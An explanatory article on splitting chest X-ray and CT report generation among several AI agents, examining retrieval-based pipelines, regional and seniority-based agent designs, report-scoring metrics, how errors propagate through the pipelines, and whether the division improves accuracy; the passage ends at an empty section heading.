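# Splitting medical image diagnosis among several AI agents: division of labour, error propagation and controllability

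## The task, the components and the claim under test

A multi-agent system for medical image diagnosis divides one diagnostic task among several AI models. One model might search an archive for similar cases, another might describe the image, and a third might write the text that the doctor reads. Chest X-ray reporting is convenient for studying these systems because the input is usually one or two images, the output is a short piece of prose, and public datasets pair such images with radiologists' reports. Designers of these systems argue that dividing the task makes the output easier to inspect, easier to correct and more often right than a single model's.

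### What the program has to write

In a radiology report, a radiologist tells the referring doctor what an image shows. *Automated radiology report generation* (Huang, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parts that the European Society of Radiology recommends: the reason for referral, the technique, the findings, the impression and any advice. Research on automatic reporting deals almost entirely with the findings and the impression. The findings describe what the radiologist observed, including relevant absences such as "no pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall), which may be what the referring doctor wanted to know. The impression summarises the findings in a sentence or two, often with a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

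In report generation, a program receives the X-ray and writes one or both of these sections. The practical motive is a shortage of radiologists. Huang and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the UK in 2023, projected to reach 40% by 2028.

The program often has less information than the radiologist had. MIMIC-CXR, one of the main datasets, comes from a Boston hospital where radiologists could see a short note on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier images (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*). A program given only the current image cannot determine whether a shadow is new, but the radiologist may well have called it "unchanged" in the report used as the reference answer.

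### The components

Most current systems are built around a multimodal language model. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. A multimodal one also has an image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers that the model processes alongside the words. Likely text is not always true, so the model can produce an unsupported finding, which is a statement about the patient that neither the image nor the record supports. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called Merlin described a hysterectomy in 86% of the abdominal CT scans whose reference report described a prostate.

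Retrieval-augmented generation is one attempt to keep the text closer to evidence. Before the model writes, a search step fetches relevant documents and adds them to its prompt. In X-ray reporting, these are often old reports on similar images. Because they describe other patients, they can supply vocabulary and plausible diagnoses but cannot establish that the new patient has any of those conditions.

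The search needs a way to compare an image with a text. An encoder turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training pulls an X-ray and its own report together in that space and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, the program computes their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

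The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. An image with the embedding (3, 4) and a report with the embedding (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system ranks all stored reports by similarity and keeps the top few.

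An agent here is a model, or a prompted copy of one, that has one role in a larger system and passes on its output. The medical literature uses the word loosely. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, describes an agent more broadly as something that perceives an environment, selects actions and pursues an objective. A pipeline is a fixed arrangement of agents in which later ones receive the output of earlier ones. An intermediate output is the text, label or set of cases that one agent passes to another, and a handoff is the point where it becomes the next agent's input. In *A Multimodal Multi-Agent Framework for Radiology Report Generation*, Yi, Xiao and Albert (2025) built a pipeline with five agents, for retrieval, drafting, refinement, image description and final synthesis.

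### Functional split and panel

"Multi-agent" covers two different designs. In a functional split, each agent does a different part of the task, as in the system of Yi and colleagues. The parts can also be anatomical. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) assign the left, right and central chest to separate agents, and a fourth agent combines their texts. In a panel, several agents answer the same question and then vote, discuss or pass their answers to a summariser. Fan and colleagues name MedAgents and MDAgents as examples. Both assign medical expert roles to language models and have them confer.

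Evidence about voting panels does not automatically apply to chains of agents, or vice versa. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent is right 80% of the time and errors are independent. A three-member panel that takes a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is wrong only when at least two members are, which happens about 10% of the time. In a chain of three such agents, where each step depends on the one before and no agent repairs an inherited error, all three steps are right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

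Real agents are not fully independent and can correct some errors, so neither figure predicts how an actual system will perform. A panel still has other answers to compare with a wrong one, whereas in a functional split there may be only one agent that looked at the image. An advantage of the split is that each agent can have the tools, training or data that suit its part. Many systems mix the two designs, so readers need to check which one each experiment tested.

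### How researchers score a report

Nearly all automatic scores compare the generated text with a reference, the report that a radiologist wrote for the same image. The older ones count shared words. BLEU calculates the fraction of words in the generated text that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions and applies a penalty if the generated text is too short. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and shared word pairs. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

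ROUGE-L and BLEU can score a sentence that contradicts the reference well above one that agrees with it. If the reference is "no pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lung, the candidate "small pleural effusion" matches two of its three words and scores 0.67 on ROUGE-L. Its BLEU score, restricted to single words and pairs, is the square root of 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.58. The candidate "pleural spaces are clear" means the same as the reference but shares only one word with it, so it scores 0.29 on ROUGE-L and zero on BLEU. When the reference is a longer normal report ("Lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion."), a candidate that differs only in changing "No" to "Small" scores 0.90 on ROUGE-L.

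BERTScore compares words by their embeddings instead of requiring exact matches. This helps with paraphrase but much less with contradiction, because opposite statements about effusions still concern the same things in nearly the same words. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which the company Harrison.ai describes its own reporting model, includes right and wrong reports on the same study whose BERTScores differ by only 0.01 to 0.09. It also includes a correct but terse answer, "Cervical spondylosis", that scored zero on BLEU and ROUGE-L.

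Clinical measures extract the medical content of each report and compare that. CheXbert, a labelling model by Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), marks 13 observations, including pleural effusion, as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, and has a fourteenth label for "no finding". CheXbert F1 then combines precision (the share of the candidate's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the reference's labels that the candidate has) into one number. The invented effusion now counts as a false positive. On reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, the labeller's average F1 was 0.798, close to a radiologist's 0.805. The labels don't record details such as size or side, so a small effusion on the left and a large one on the right receive the same label.

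RadGraph F1 is finer-grained. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model trained to mark each anatomical term and each observation in a report, classify the observations as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent, and link the marked items with relations such as "located at". These items and relations form a graph, and the score measures how much the graphs of the two reports overlap. In the example, "effusion" changes from absent to present and no longer matches, but "pleural" still does, so the wrong sentence can get partial credit.

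GREEN, by Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), has a language model read both reports, list the findings that match and count errors in six categories, such as a false finding, a missed finding or a wrong location. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

and zero if nothing matches. The bare effusion pair gets zero. In the three-sentence report, a grader that accepts the two normal statements as matches would give 2/3, which is generous to a report whose only abnormal finding is false.

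These scores are usually compared with radiologists' judgements on ReXVal, a set of 200 candidate reports in which six radiologists counted the errors. Agreement is measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Ostmeier and colleagues found a τ of 0.63 for GREEN and 0.47 for RadGraph F1. In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) devised a harder test of 30 cases, in which a score had to rank candidate reports as three chest radiologists did. ROUGE-L passed 2 cases, BLEU 4, RadGraph 5, CheXbert 8 and GREEN 10. Their own measure passed all 30, but they built the cases around distinctions it draws, such as the patient's age, which makes the test especially hard for the other scores.

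Word overlap has some value as a measure of report quality, and clinical measures are not always better. In the ReXVal results of Baharoon and colleagues, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, correlated more strongly with radiologists' counts of significant errors than CheXbert, a clinical measure, in all four groups of 50 reports (τ of 0.54 to 0.67, against 0.18 to 0.46). Over many reports, shared wording probably goes with shared findings. Word overlap fails when the diagnosis depends on a single word, which is a serious weakness in medicine.

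A general language model can also score reports. Yi and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate each report from 1 to 10 on coverage of key findings, consistency with the original report, diagnostic accuracy, style and conciseness. Such scores can take meaning into account, but they come without a list of errors that anyone could check, and Yi and colleagues did not compare them with radiologists' ratings. They also used BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR (another word-matching score), but none of the three clinical measures.

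All these methods compare the generated text with the radiologist's, so a true finding that the radiologist left out counts as an invention. Improving the scorer cannot fix this. Radiologists also disagree about which errors matter. On a set of CT reports, Corbière and colleagues measured an agreement between experts of 0.69 on the number of errors but only 0.40 on the number of significant ones.

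### The two datasets

MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Each study includes the free-text report a radiologist dictated during routine care.

IU X-ray, from Indiana, is far smaller, with 7,470 frontal and lateral images and 3,955 reports according to *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*. Most of its studies are normal. In the test portions that Corbière and colleagues scored, IU X-ray reports contained 0.65 significant findings on average, compared with 2.9 in MIMIC-CXR.

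That difference affects how to interpret results. Corbière and colleagues compared ten chest X-ray models with a fixed template that reports everything as normal, regardless of the image. On MIMIC-CXR, the template averaged 2.53 significant errors per report and the best model 2.08. On IU X-ray, the figures were 0.38 and 0.37. A system can therefore appear to perform well on IU X-ray by writing fluent normal reports, and this is the only dataset on which Yi and colleagues tested their pipeline.

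### The claim

Yi and colleagues write that their modular design permits "more controllable and interpretable generation", and they report better clinical accuracy. This makes three separate claims, which are that a reader can see where a statement in the report came from, that someone can correct the report by intervening at one agent (the sense of "controllable" that matters here), and that the report contains fewer errors than a single model would have made. Any of these can be true without the others. A pipeline might be more accurate only because one of its agents runs on a stronger model, while its intermediate texts have little effect on the final wording. It might also show every step and still end with an agent that ignores a doctor's correction. The scoring program of Corbière and colleagues, which extracts findings, matches them and grades the differences in separate stages, is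 a small example of one benefit appearing without another. On ReXVal it agreed with radiologists no better than a single call to the same language model (0.79 against 0.81), but its stages left a record that radiologists could check finding by finding.

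## How the work is divided, and who sees the image

Yi and colleagues built a pipeline of five agents, only two of which receive the patient's X-ray. One uses it to search for old reports, and the other writes a short description of it. The remaining three, including the one that writes the final report, work from text alone.

### The five agents

The retrieval agent takes the X-ray and returns five reports on other patients. It uses CLIP, an encoder for images and texts, which Yi and colleagues trained further on 3,000 image–report pairs from MIMIC-CXR. It needs no written instruction, because it only ranks 2,068 reports from the training portion of IU X-ray by cosine similarity to the image and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Five is a compromise, because a shorter list might miss something relevant and a longer one would add noise.

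The draft agent is GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. It receives the five reports, and its task is to pick out the findings they share, prioritise the medically relevant ones and arrange them as a preliminary report. Yi and colleagues compare this to a radiologist reviewing similar past cases, but a radiologist would also have the new X-ray on the screen. The draft agent receives only the past reports, so its preliminary report summarises findings from five other patients.

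The refiner, also GPT-4o, reduces the preliminary report and the five retrieved reports to one paragraph of key findings. Its input must clearly support every sentence it writes, and it may not speculate or reword beyond restating the facts.

Only the vision agent puts the image into words. It runs on LLaVA-Med 1.5, a medical multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading general models. It receives the X-ray and writes a caption about the main regions of the chest, such as the lungs and the mediastinum (the space between them, which holds the heart). It is instructed to give visible observations in the style of a radiology report and not to make unclear statements.

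The synthesis agent, also GPT-4o, merges these texts into the final report. It may include only observations that the textual or visual inputs explicitly support, and it should preserve the core clinical content of each input. Yi and colleagues describe those inputs in two slightly different ways. In their introduction, the agent combines the outputs of the vision, retrieval and refiner agents, which would include the five retrieved reports. In their method section, it combines the preliminary report, the key findings and the caption, so the preliminary report replaces the retrieved ones. In both descriptions, the "visual input" is the caption. GPT-4o can accept images, but this design gives it only text.

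The arrangement is a fork and a join, not a chain. One branch runs from the X-ray through retrieval, drafting and refinement. The other runs from the X-ray through the vision agent alone, so the two can operate at the same time, and they meet at the synthesis agent. Writing *x* for the X-ray, the version in the method section is:

- *R* = retrieve(*x*), the five old reports
- *D* = draft(*R*), the preliminary report
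- *F* = refine(*D*, *R*), the key findings
- *C* = caption(*x*)
- final report = synthesise(*D*, *F*, *C*)

Since *D* and *F* both come from *R*, the X-ray affects the final report only through which five old reports are retrieved (*R*) and what the caption says (*C*). This also holds if the synthesis agent receives *R* in place of *D*. If the search returned the same five reports and LLaVA-Med wrote the same caption for two patients with quite different X-rays, both would get the same final report, apart from chance variation in the wording.

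The refiner's rule therefore keeps GPT-4o from adding inventions of its own, but it doesn't ensure that the report is true of the patient. The refiner compares each sentence with reports on five other patients and with a draft made from those reports, so a false sentence can still pass.

There is still a reasonable case for the design, because a small medical model may describe an image adequately but write a poor report, while GPT-4o writes well and can use the old reports as examples of what a complete report covers. In one example from Yi and colleagues, the vision agent's caption missed important observations, but the full pipeline's report included "pleural effusion" and a sentence on degenerative changes in the spine. They describe this wording as common in prior reports, and it brought the text closer to the radiologist's. The borrowed wording fitted that patient, but the pipeline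 could also insert common phrases into a report where they are wrong.

### A patient without an effusion

For example, suppose a woman has an enlarged heart and no fluid around her lungs. Her costophrenic angles, the corners between the ribs and the diaphragm where fluid tends to collect first, are sharp on both sides.

The retrieval agent finds the five reports that best match her X-ray, mostly because of the heart. All five describe an enlarged heart. Four also describe a small left pleural effusion, because the two often occur together, and the fifth describes no effusion. The search compares her X-ray with each report as a whole, and these reports fit it in most respects, so nothing has gone wrong yet. *MAC-RRG* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) identifies matching on whole images or whole reports as a general weakness of retrieval for X-ray reports, because a close overall match can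 still differ on particular findings.

The draft agent looks for shared findings and writes: "The heart is enlarged. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." Four out of five similar patients had an effusion, but the draft omits this proportion and states without qualification that this patient has one.

The refiner then writes "Enlarged heart with small left pleural effusion." This follows its rule, because the effusion appears in the draft and in four of the retrieved reports.

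This branch is reasonable as a statistical estimate. If the five reports are representative of patients like her, about 80% of them have an effusion, and a report that mentions one will usually be right. But she is among the 20% who don't have one, and the evidence for that is in her X-ray.

So the outcome depends on the vision agent. Suppose LLaVA-Med writes, "The heart is enlarged. The lungs are clear." Both sentences are true, but neither mentions the space around the lungs. The synthesis agent then has two texts that mention an effusion and a third that does not contradict them. Its instructions are to preserve the core content of each input, so it would very likely include the effusion in the report.

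Suppose instead that the caption adds "The costophrenic angles are sharp." The synthesis agent's rule does not resolve the conflict between the texts, because it allows anything that either the textual or the visual inputs support. It now matters which of the two descriptions of the agent's inputs is correct. If the agent receives the five old reports, it could detect that one of them has no effusion and that all five concern other patients. If it receives the draft and the key findings, both would state an effusion and seem to be separate evidence, although they derive from the same four reports. In either case, the agent cannot check the left costophrenic angle in the image.

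The structure can also lose a finding. Most IU X-ray studies are normal, so a patient with a small lung nodule could easily be matched with five normal reports. The nodule would then appear in the final text only if the caption mentioned it.

### Relying on one caption

The vision agent writes its caption without access to the other branch's claims, so it cannot select the details that will matter later. *OmniMemBench* (2026), a non-medical test of how AI systems store images, sound and other media for later use, provides some evidence of this problem in the systems that captioned each item before any question arrived. The captions tended to keep a coarse description and lose the detail that a question later asked about. In one case, they recorded that a piece of music was in a blues style but left out the reggae-fusion rhythm and the male singer, which the correct answer required.

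The same test suggests that access to the original is not always better. All four methods that researchers tested both ways scored lower when they stored the original media than when they stored captions, by 0.081 on average. This was partly because text queries often failed to find the right item, a problem that an X-ray pipeline would not have if it already had the patient's image. But it could still misread the image. One model in *OmniMemBench* received the correct picture and described a purple flagpole as grey. Giving the synthesis agent the X-ray would let it check the effusion, but it might misread the X-ray too.

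Letting the later agent ask questions would take fewer resources. In *SeeingEye* (2025), another non-medical system, a text-only reasoning agent works with an agent that describes the image. If the description lacks something, the reasoning agent can request more detail about part of the picture before it answers. The five-agent pipeline doesn't allow such requests. If it did, the synthesis agent in the invented case could have asked whether the left costophrenic angle was sharp.

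### Other ways to divide the work

Other systems divide the task differently. RadCouncil, an early system described in *Enhancing LLMs for Impression Generation in Radiology Reports through a Multi-Agent System* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), separates retrieval, writing and review. *MARCH* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents the ranks of a radiology department. Baba and colleagues divide the chest by region, and *EviAgent* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to direct a set of specialised tools.

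| System | Basis of the split | What receives the image | Intended gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Retrieval, writing, review | Nothing; a radiologist has already written the findings | Better wording, fewer inconsistencies |
| Yi and colleagues | Retrieval, drafting, refinement, description, synthesis | Retrieval and vision agents | Factual accuracy, controllability |
| Lin and colleagues | Seniority | Resident and retrieval agents | Fewer errors through review |
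| Baba and colleagues | Body region | Regional agents, probably also the integrating agent | Correct left and right, more detail |
| Qi and colleagues | Specialised tools | Planner, imaging tools and retrieval | Findings traceable to evidence |

RadCouncil has the easiest task of the five, because it only has to turn a radiologist's findings into an impression. Its retriever compares the new findings with 1,800 old reports from Massachusetts General Hospital and passes on the ten most similar. A "Radiologist" agent, running on Meta's Llama-3.1-70b, writes the impression with those examples in its prompt. A "Reviewer" agent on the same model compares the impression with the findings and can send it back, for up to three rounds. The Reviewer does not receive the ten examples. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the long prompt caused the Radiologist's errors and hoped that an agent with a shorter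 prompt would detect them.

In their sample case, the findings included "No gross pulmonary edema" (no obvious fluid in the lung tissue). But the first draft of the impression referred to a mild oedema "previously noted", which had no basis in the findings. The reviewer pointed out the mismatch and the writer removed the reference.

RadCouncil's reviewer and the refiner in Yi and colleagues' five-agent pipeline both check a text against its input, but the inputs are about different things. The reviewer has findings on the patient in question, written by a person who looked at the X-ray, so a mismatch is a sign of error. The five-agent pipeline starts from an image and has no such text. The nearest substitute is LLaVA-Med's caption, which the refiner does not receive.

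#### Seniority: resident, fellow and attending

Lin and colleagues work with chest CT scans, which are three-dimensional. They model their system on how a teaching hospital reviews its reports. A resident (a doctor in training) writes a draft. A fellow, who is more senior, reviews it independently and reinterprets the scan if necessary. If they still disagree, the attending radiologist does a parallel reading and decides.

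The resident agent receives the scan. A segmentation model divides it into ten regions, such as the lungs, heart and bones, and a three-dimensional image encoder processes the whole scan and each region. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Lin and colleagues trained on scans paired with reports, writes a passage on each region.

The system then searches the training set of 24,128 scans for similar cases in three ways: by comparing the scan with other scans, by comparing it with the text of reports, and by comparing the pattern of 18 abnormalities that a classifier predicts. Each retrieval agent passes its top three cases to a fellow agent, which runs on GPT-4.1 and revises the resident's draft. There are three fellows by default, and the attending agent, GPT-4o, merges their versions.

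In the discussion that follows, each fellow agrees or disagrees with the merged report, rates its own confidence from 1 to 3 and gives reasons and evidence. The attending revises the report and decides whether to hold another round. It should stop if everyone agrees, or if the dissenters are unsure and have no convincing evidence. It should continue, up to a fixed maximum of rounds, if most fellows disagree or if one objects strongly with evidence worth discussing. MARCH combines a functional split with a panel, because the fellows all revise the same draft and then confer.

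In the prompts that Lin and colleagues print, the fellow and attending agents receive only text, so they cannot look at the CT again as a human fellow in a hospital can. Instead, the fellow agent compares the draft with retrieved reports on three other patients and makes changes to resolve the discrepancies. A discrepancy may mean that the resident agent made a mistake, but it may equally mean that this patient differs from the other three. In the later rounds, the fellows must also choose their evidence from the retrieved material, so even a confident, well-supported objection relies on other patients' reports.

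In their case study, the resident agent reported no nodules in the lungs. The fellows added a few tiny nonspecific nodules, along with scarring and mild widening of the airways, and the final report kept all of these. The additions may well be right, because the retrieval step uses the scan, and a scan with nodules is likely to match others that have them. But 697 of the 1,564 test scans (about 45%) have a nodule, so many retrieved reports would mention one even if the match was poor. Neither the fellows nor the attending could check the scan to find out which explanation was correct.

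#### Body region

Splitting the work by region gives each image-reading agent its own part of the image to inspect. Baba and colleagues assign the left lung, left costophrenic angle and left collarbone to one agent, the same structures on the right to another, and the heart, windpipe, aortic arch and spine to a third. In the invented case, an agent would have been assigned to inspect the corner where the supposed effusion lay.

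Dividing the work by side is meant mainly to improve laterality, the distinction between left and right. Baba and colleagues cite research in which multimodal models tended to process an image as a whole and struggled with the relations between its regions. Their right-hand and left-hand agents do appear to keep to their sides, since each agent's text scored almost zero on findings from the opposite side.

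The agents learn this division of work through training as well as prompts. All four start as copies of MedGemma-4B, a medical multimodal model from Google, and then train together by reinforcement learning. The system writes trial reports, a program scores the final text, and training makes the choices that led to higher-scoring reports more likely. Every agent receives the same score, which is the sum of CheXbert accuracy, RadGraph F1 and ROUGE-L. The copies do not share parameters, so each can adapt to its role and to the behaviour of the others. Yi and colleagues, by contrast, trained only their retrieval agent and used instructions to assign roles to the other four. The regional system takes 1.28 seconds per report when the three regional agents run in parallel, compared with 0.66 seconds for a single copy of the model.

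Baba and colleagues describe the integrating agent as working from the three regional texts, but it probably has the X-ray too. In their published example, it added that the patient had surgical clips and signs of an earlier operation through the breastbone. They present this as a global finding that belonged to none of the regions, and it agreed with the radiologist's report. The agent could hardly have known this from the regional texts alone.

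#### Tools under a planner

Qi and colleagues give most of the decisions to one planner, an open multimodal model named Qwen3-VL-8B. It receives the X-ray, makes a rough plan and then chooses one tool after another, for at most ten rounds. A classifier lists the diseases it detects. Other tools identify the direction of the X-ray beam, draw a box around a named finding or outline an anatomical structure. The planner can also search the web and retrieve past cases from 14 small collections, one for each diagnostic label. Each tool counts as an agent in the sense used here. Finally, Qwen3-VL-8B extracts the useful results from the log and writes the report from them.

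Almost every part of this system can use the image, but the classifier has more influence than the rest. Its labels determine which findings the planner tries to locate and which collections it searches. If the classifier wrongly listed an effusion for the woman in the invented case, the retrieval tool would fetch reports from the effusion collection.

Qi and colleagues hope to gain a record that links each finding to a tool. In one of their examples, the system reported pulmonary oedema and an opacity (a whitish area) in the left lung, whereas the radiologist had described opacities at the base of both lungs and only mild congestion. A reader could trace each error in the log, which showed that the box-drawing tool had marked the opacity on the left only and that the classifier had listed oedema.

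### Keeping the image in view

In *CogRad*, Khan, Maqsood and colleagues (2026) criticise both the five-agent pipeline and the regional system for relying on text at the handoffs. They object that Yi and colleagues use the visual evidence in only one stage. In their own design, four agents share an image encoder and exchange numbers instead of sentences. A "Scout" rates regions of the X-ray for signs of abnormality, an "Investigator" examines the suspicious ones in more detail, and a "Writer" turns the results into input for a language model. A "Verifier" then scores each sentence of the draft from 0 to 1 for how well the image supports it. If a score is below a threshold such as 0.5, the system goes back to the image, at most twice.

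That check uses the right standard, this patient's X-ray. However, a doctor can do very little with a list of several thousand numbers, whereas they can read a caption or a list of key findings and disagree with it. Khan and colleagues can display which parts of the image each region covers and how suspicious the Scout rated it, which is useful but much less specific than a sentence.

Designers can keep handoffs readable and still give the image to the agents that review the text. In *Route, Retrieve, Reflect, Repair* (Sayeedi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a router first chooses a suitable prompt, mainly from the patient's history and the details of the examination. The other three agents receive the X-ray. One writes several drafts and draws boxes around suspected abnormalities. The next compares each draft with the image and lists its problems under headings such as wrong side, missing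 finding or unsupported claim. The last uses the list and the image to revise the chosen draft. If a draft reports an effusion that isn't there, a later agent can check the X-ray for it, but may misread the image in the same way if it runs on the same model as the writer.

The system of Wang and colleagues also returns to the image before producing the final text. It writes a first report from the X-ray, extracts the anatomical terms and disorders, and looks them up in a network of related medical terms and a collection of medical texts. The language model then writes the report again from this material and the encoded image. An enlarged heart in the first report could well bring up effusion as a related term, as it did in the invented case, but here the language model can check the association against the X-ray.

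*A Multi-Agent System for Complex Reasoning in Radiology Visual Question Answering* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the group behind the five-agent pipeline. It answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and the model that answers sees the image but the model that checks the answer does not. MedGemma receives the image and the retrieved examples together, so it can compare the examples with the patient's X-ray. A text-only model, MMed-Llama-3-8B, then estimates how likely MedGemma's answer is to be right. If that estimate is below 0.7, the text-only model reconsiders the question using the retrieved examples and can replace the answer. In the published case, MedGemma chose pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and the text-only model correctly changed this to congestive heart failure. It had not seen the X-ray, but the retrieved examples included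 questions with heart failure among their options.

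## Whether the split itself makes reports more accurate

A fair test would compare a split system with a single agent that has the same underlying model, the same information and the same amount of computing. If the models differ, a pipeline that includes GPT-4o may produce better reports because GPT-4o writes well. If only the pipeline can search an archive, the archive may explain the gain. The amount of computing matters because a language model usually does better with several attempts than with one. In self-consistency, one model answers the same question many times and a program keeps the most common answer. This can improve accuracy without any roles or handoffs, so a pipeline that makes five calls to a model should be compared with a single agent that also gets five calls. None of the medical experiments below meets all three conditions, although a few meet two.

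### The five-agent pipeline

Yi and colleagues compared their pipeline with LLaVA-Med, the model behind their vision agent, writing reports alone. On 590 test cases from IU X-ray, ROUGE-L rose from 0.154 with LLaVA-Med to 0.247 with the pipeline, BLEU from 0.004 to 0.047, and BERTScore from 0.862 to 0.882. Claude 3 Opus, scoring the reports out of 10, rated the pipeline higher on diagnostic accuracy (8.26 against 7.78) and coverage of key findings (6.36 against 5.86), and slightly higher on style and conciseness. It rated the pipeline lower on consistency with the original report (6.74 against 6.94).

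Yi and colleagues suggest that combining retrieved reports, key findings and a caption made the final text less coherent, and they cite earlier work in which retrieval brought in irrelevant material. If the pipeline added common findings to reports, including some where they didn't belong, that would also improve coverage and worsen consistency. But the drop is only 0.2 points on a scale that nobody checked against radiologists, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

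The gains are larger, but they don't show that the division helped. The baseline lacked GPT-4o, which wrote three of the pipeline's texts, and it had no old reports to consult. Those reports came from the training portion of IU X-ray, so they shared the style of the reference answers. Copying their phrasing would raise BLEU and ROUGE even if the pipeline identified no more findings correctly. A list of published scores that Baba and colleagues compiled suggests how much such scores depend on phrasing. R2Gen, a single model from 2020 that trains on reports from the dataset, has a ROUGE-L of 0.371 on IU X-ray, well above the pipeline's 0.247. (On METEOR the order is reversed, at 0.187 and 0.362, and the two groups may not have scored exactly the same sections of the reports.)

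A more informative baseline would be GPT-4o with the X-ray and the same five reports in a single prompt. If it scored as well as the pipeline, the separate drafting, refining and captioning steps would have added nothing to accuracy. Yi and colleagues did not run this comparison. They also left to future work an ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. They asked whether each agent plays a meaningful role, but their only evidence on this is one worked example.

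### One model, divided by region

Baba and colleagues ran a much better controlled test of their regional system. They used MedGemma-4B throughout and gave it the same X-rays whether it worked alone or as several agents. They compared a single untrained copy that wrote whole reports with four untrained copies that followed the regional workflow and differed only in their prompts. They also trained a single copy by reinforcement learning, and trained the four agents together. The table gives the results for reports with both findings and impression.

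| System | MIMIC-CXR: RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | IU X-ray: RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 0.209 | 0.523 | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.469 | 0.653 |
| Four agents, untrained | 0.106 | 0.309 | 0.344 | 0.141 | 0.348 | 0.649 |
| Single model, trained | 0.299 | 0.502 | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.495 | 0.629 |
| Four agents, trained with individual rewards | 0.292 | 0.518 | 0.369 | 0.349 | 0.478 | 0.614 |
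| Four agents, trained with a shared reward | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.516 | 0.659 |

Splitting the untrained model into several agents made its reports much worse. On MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph F1 fell by about half and CheXbert F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.309. GREEN fell less, and hardly at all on IU X-ray, but every score Baba and colleagues computed fell on both datasets. They attribute the drop to MedGemma's training, which had not prepared it for these roles or for coordinating with other agents.

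That is a warning for any system that assigns roles by prompt alone, as the five-agent pipeline does for every agent except retrieval. It doesn't prove that such systems fail, because MedGemma-4B is a small model and GPT-4o is probably better at following unfamiliar instructions.

#### How the agents train together

For each training X-ray, the regional system makes 16 complete attempts. A program scores the final report from each one, and then works out how the attempt compares with the other 15:

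advantage = (score − mean of the 16 scores) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose eight attempts score 1.0 and the other eight score 1.4. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the better attempts have an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. Training makes the agents more likely to write what they wrote in the better attempts and less likely to write what they wrote in the worse ones.

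All four agents share the advantage, so training penalises an agent for a correct description of the left lung when a mistake about the right lung spoils the report. This should largely even out over many attempts, because a correct description of the left lung will appear more often in good reports than in bad ones.

Baba and colleagues also tried giving each regional agent its own reward. They had the integrating agent rewrite the report without that agent's text and used the resulting drop in score as the agent's reward. This produced lower scores than the shared reward on every measure in the table. They suggest that the rewritten reports were a poor measure of each agent's contribution, because the integrating agent would never receive an incomplete set of texts in normal use.

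#### What the division added

Most of the improvement in RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR came from training, which raised the single model's score from 0.209 to 0.299. Dividing the work among trained agents raised it to 0.316. The division improved CheXbert F1 more, from 0.502 for the trained single model to 0.556 for the trained agents. The agents with a shared reward beat the trained single model on all three clinical measures and both datasets, which is evidence that a split can help once the agents have trained for it.

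The size of the benefit is less certain. CheXbert accuracy and RadGraph F1 were part of the reward, so training directly targeted two of the clinical measures on which the system later did well. On GREEN, which was not part of the reward, the trained agents beat the untrained MedGemma by only 0.010 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.006 on IU X-ray. The table has no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The version with individual rewards has the same division of labour but does no better overall than the trained single model, so a change in training was enough to remove the advantage.

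The four agents also used more computing than the single model. Together they have four times as many parameters, and when they ran one after another they took four times as long, at 2.64 seconds per report. Baba and colleagues did not test a trained single model with four attempts, or a single model four times the size.

The best evidence for this particular division concerns left and right. Baba and colleagues recalculated RadGraph F1 using only the parts of each graph connected to "left", "right", "left lung" or "right lung". The trained agents beat the trained single model in seven of the eight comparisons. On MIMIC-CXR, the score rose from 0.142 to 0.277 for "right" and from 0.144 to 0.184 for "left". The regional agents' own texts scored about as well on their assigned sides as the final report did, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the integrating agent. The design was meant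 to help distinguish left from right, and it isn't obvious why extra computation alone would help most with that. However, the scores are still far below the maximum of 1, so the design has not solved the problem of confusing left and right.

Baba and colleagues also asked six physicians to compare the system's reports with the original ones on 10 images from MIMIC-CXR. The physicians saw each X-ray with the two reports in random order and didn't know which was which. They rated completeness, correctness, conciseness, readability and clinical usefulness, and chose the report they preferred overall. The votes were nearly even, slightly favouring the system. Ten images are very few, and the comparison could not measure the effect of the split because the physicians saw no reports from the single model.

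### Adding tools to an untrained model

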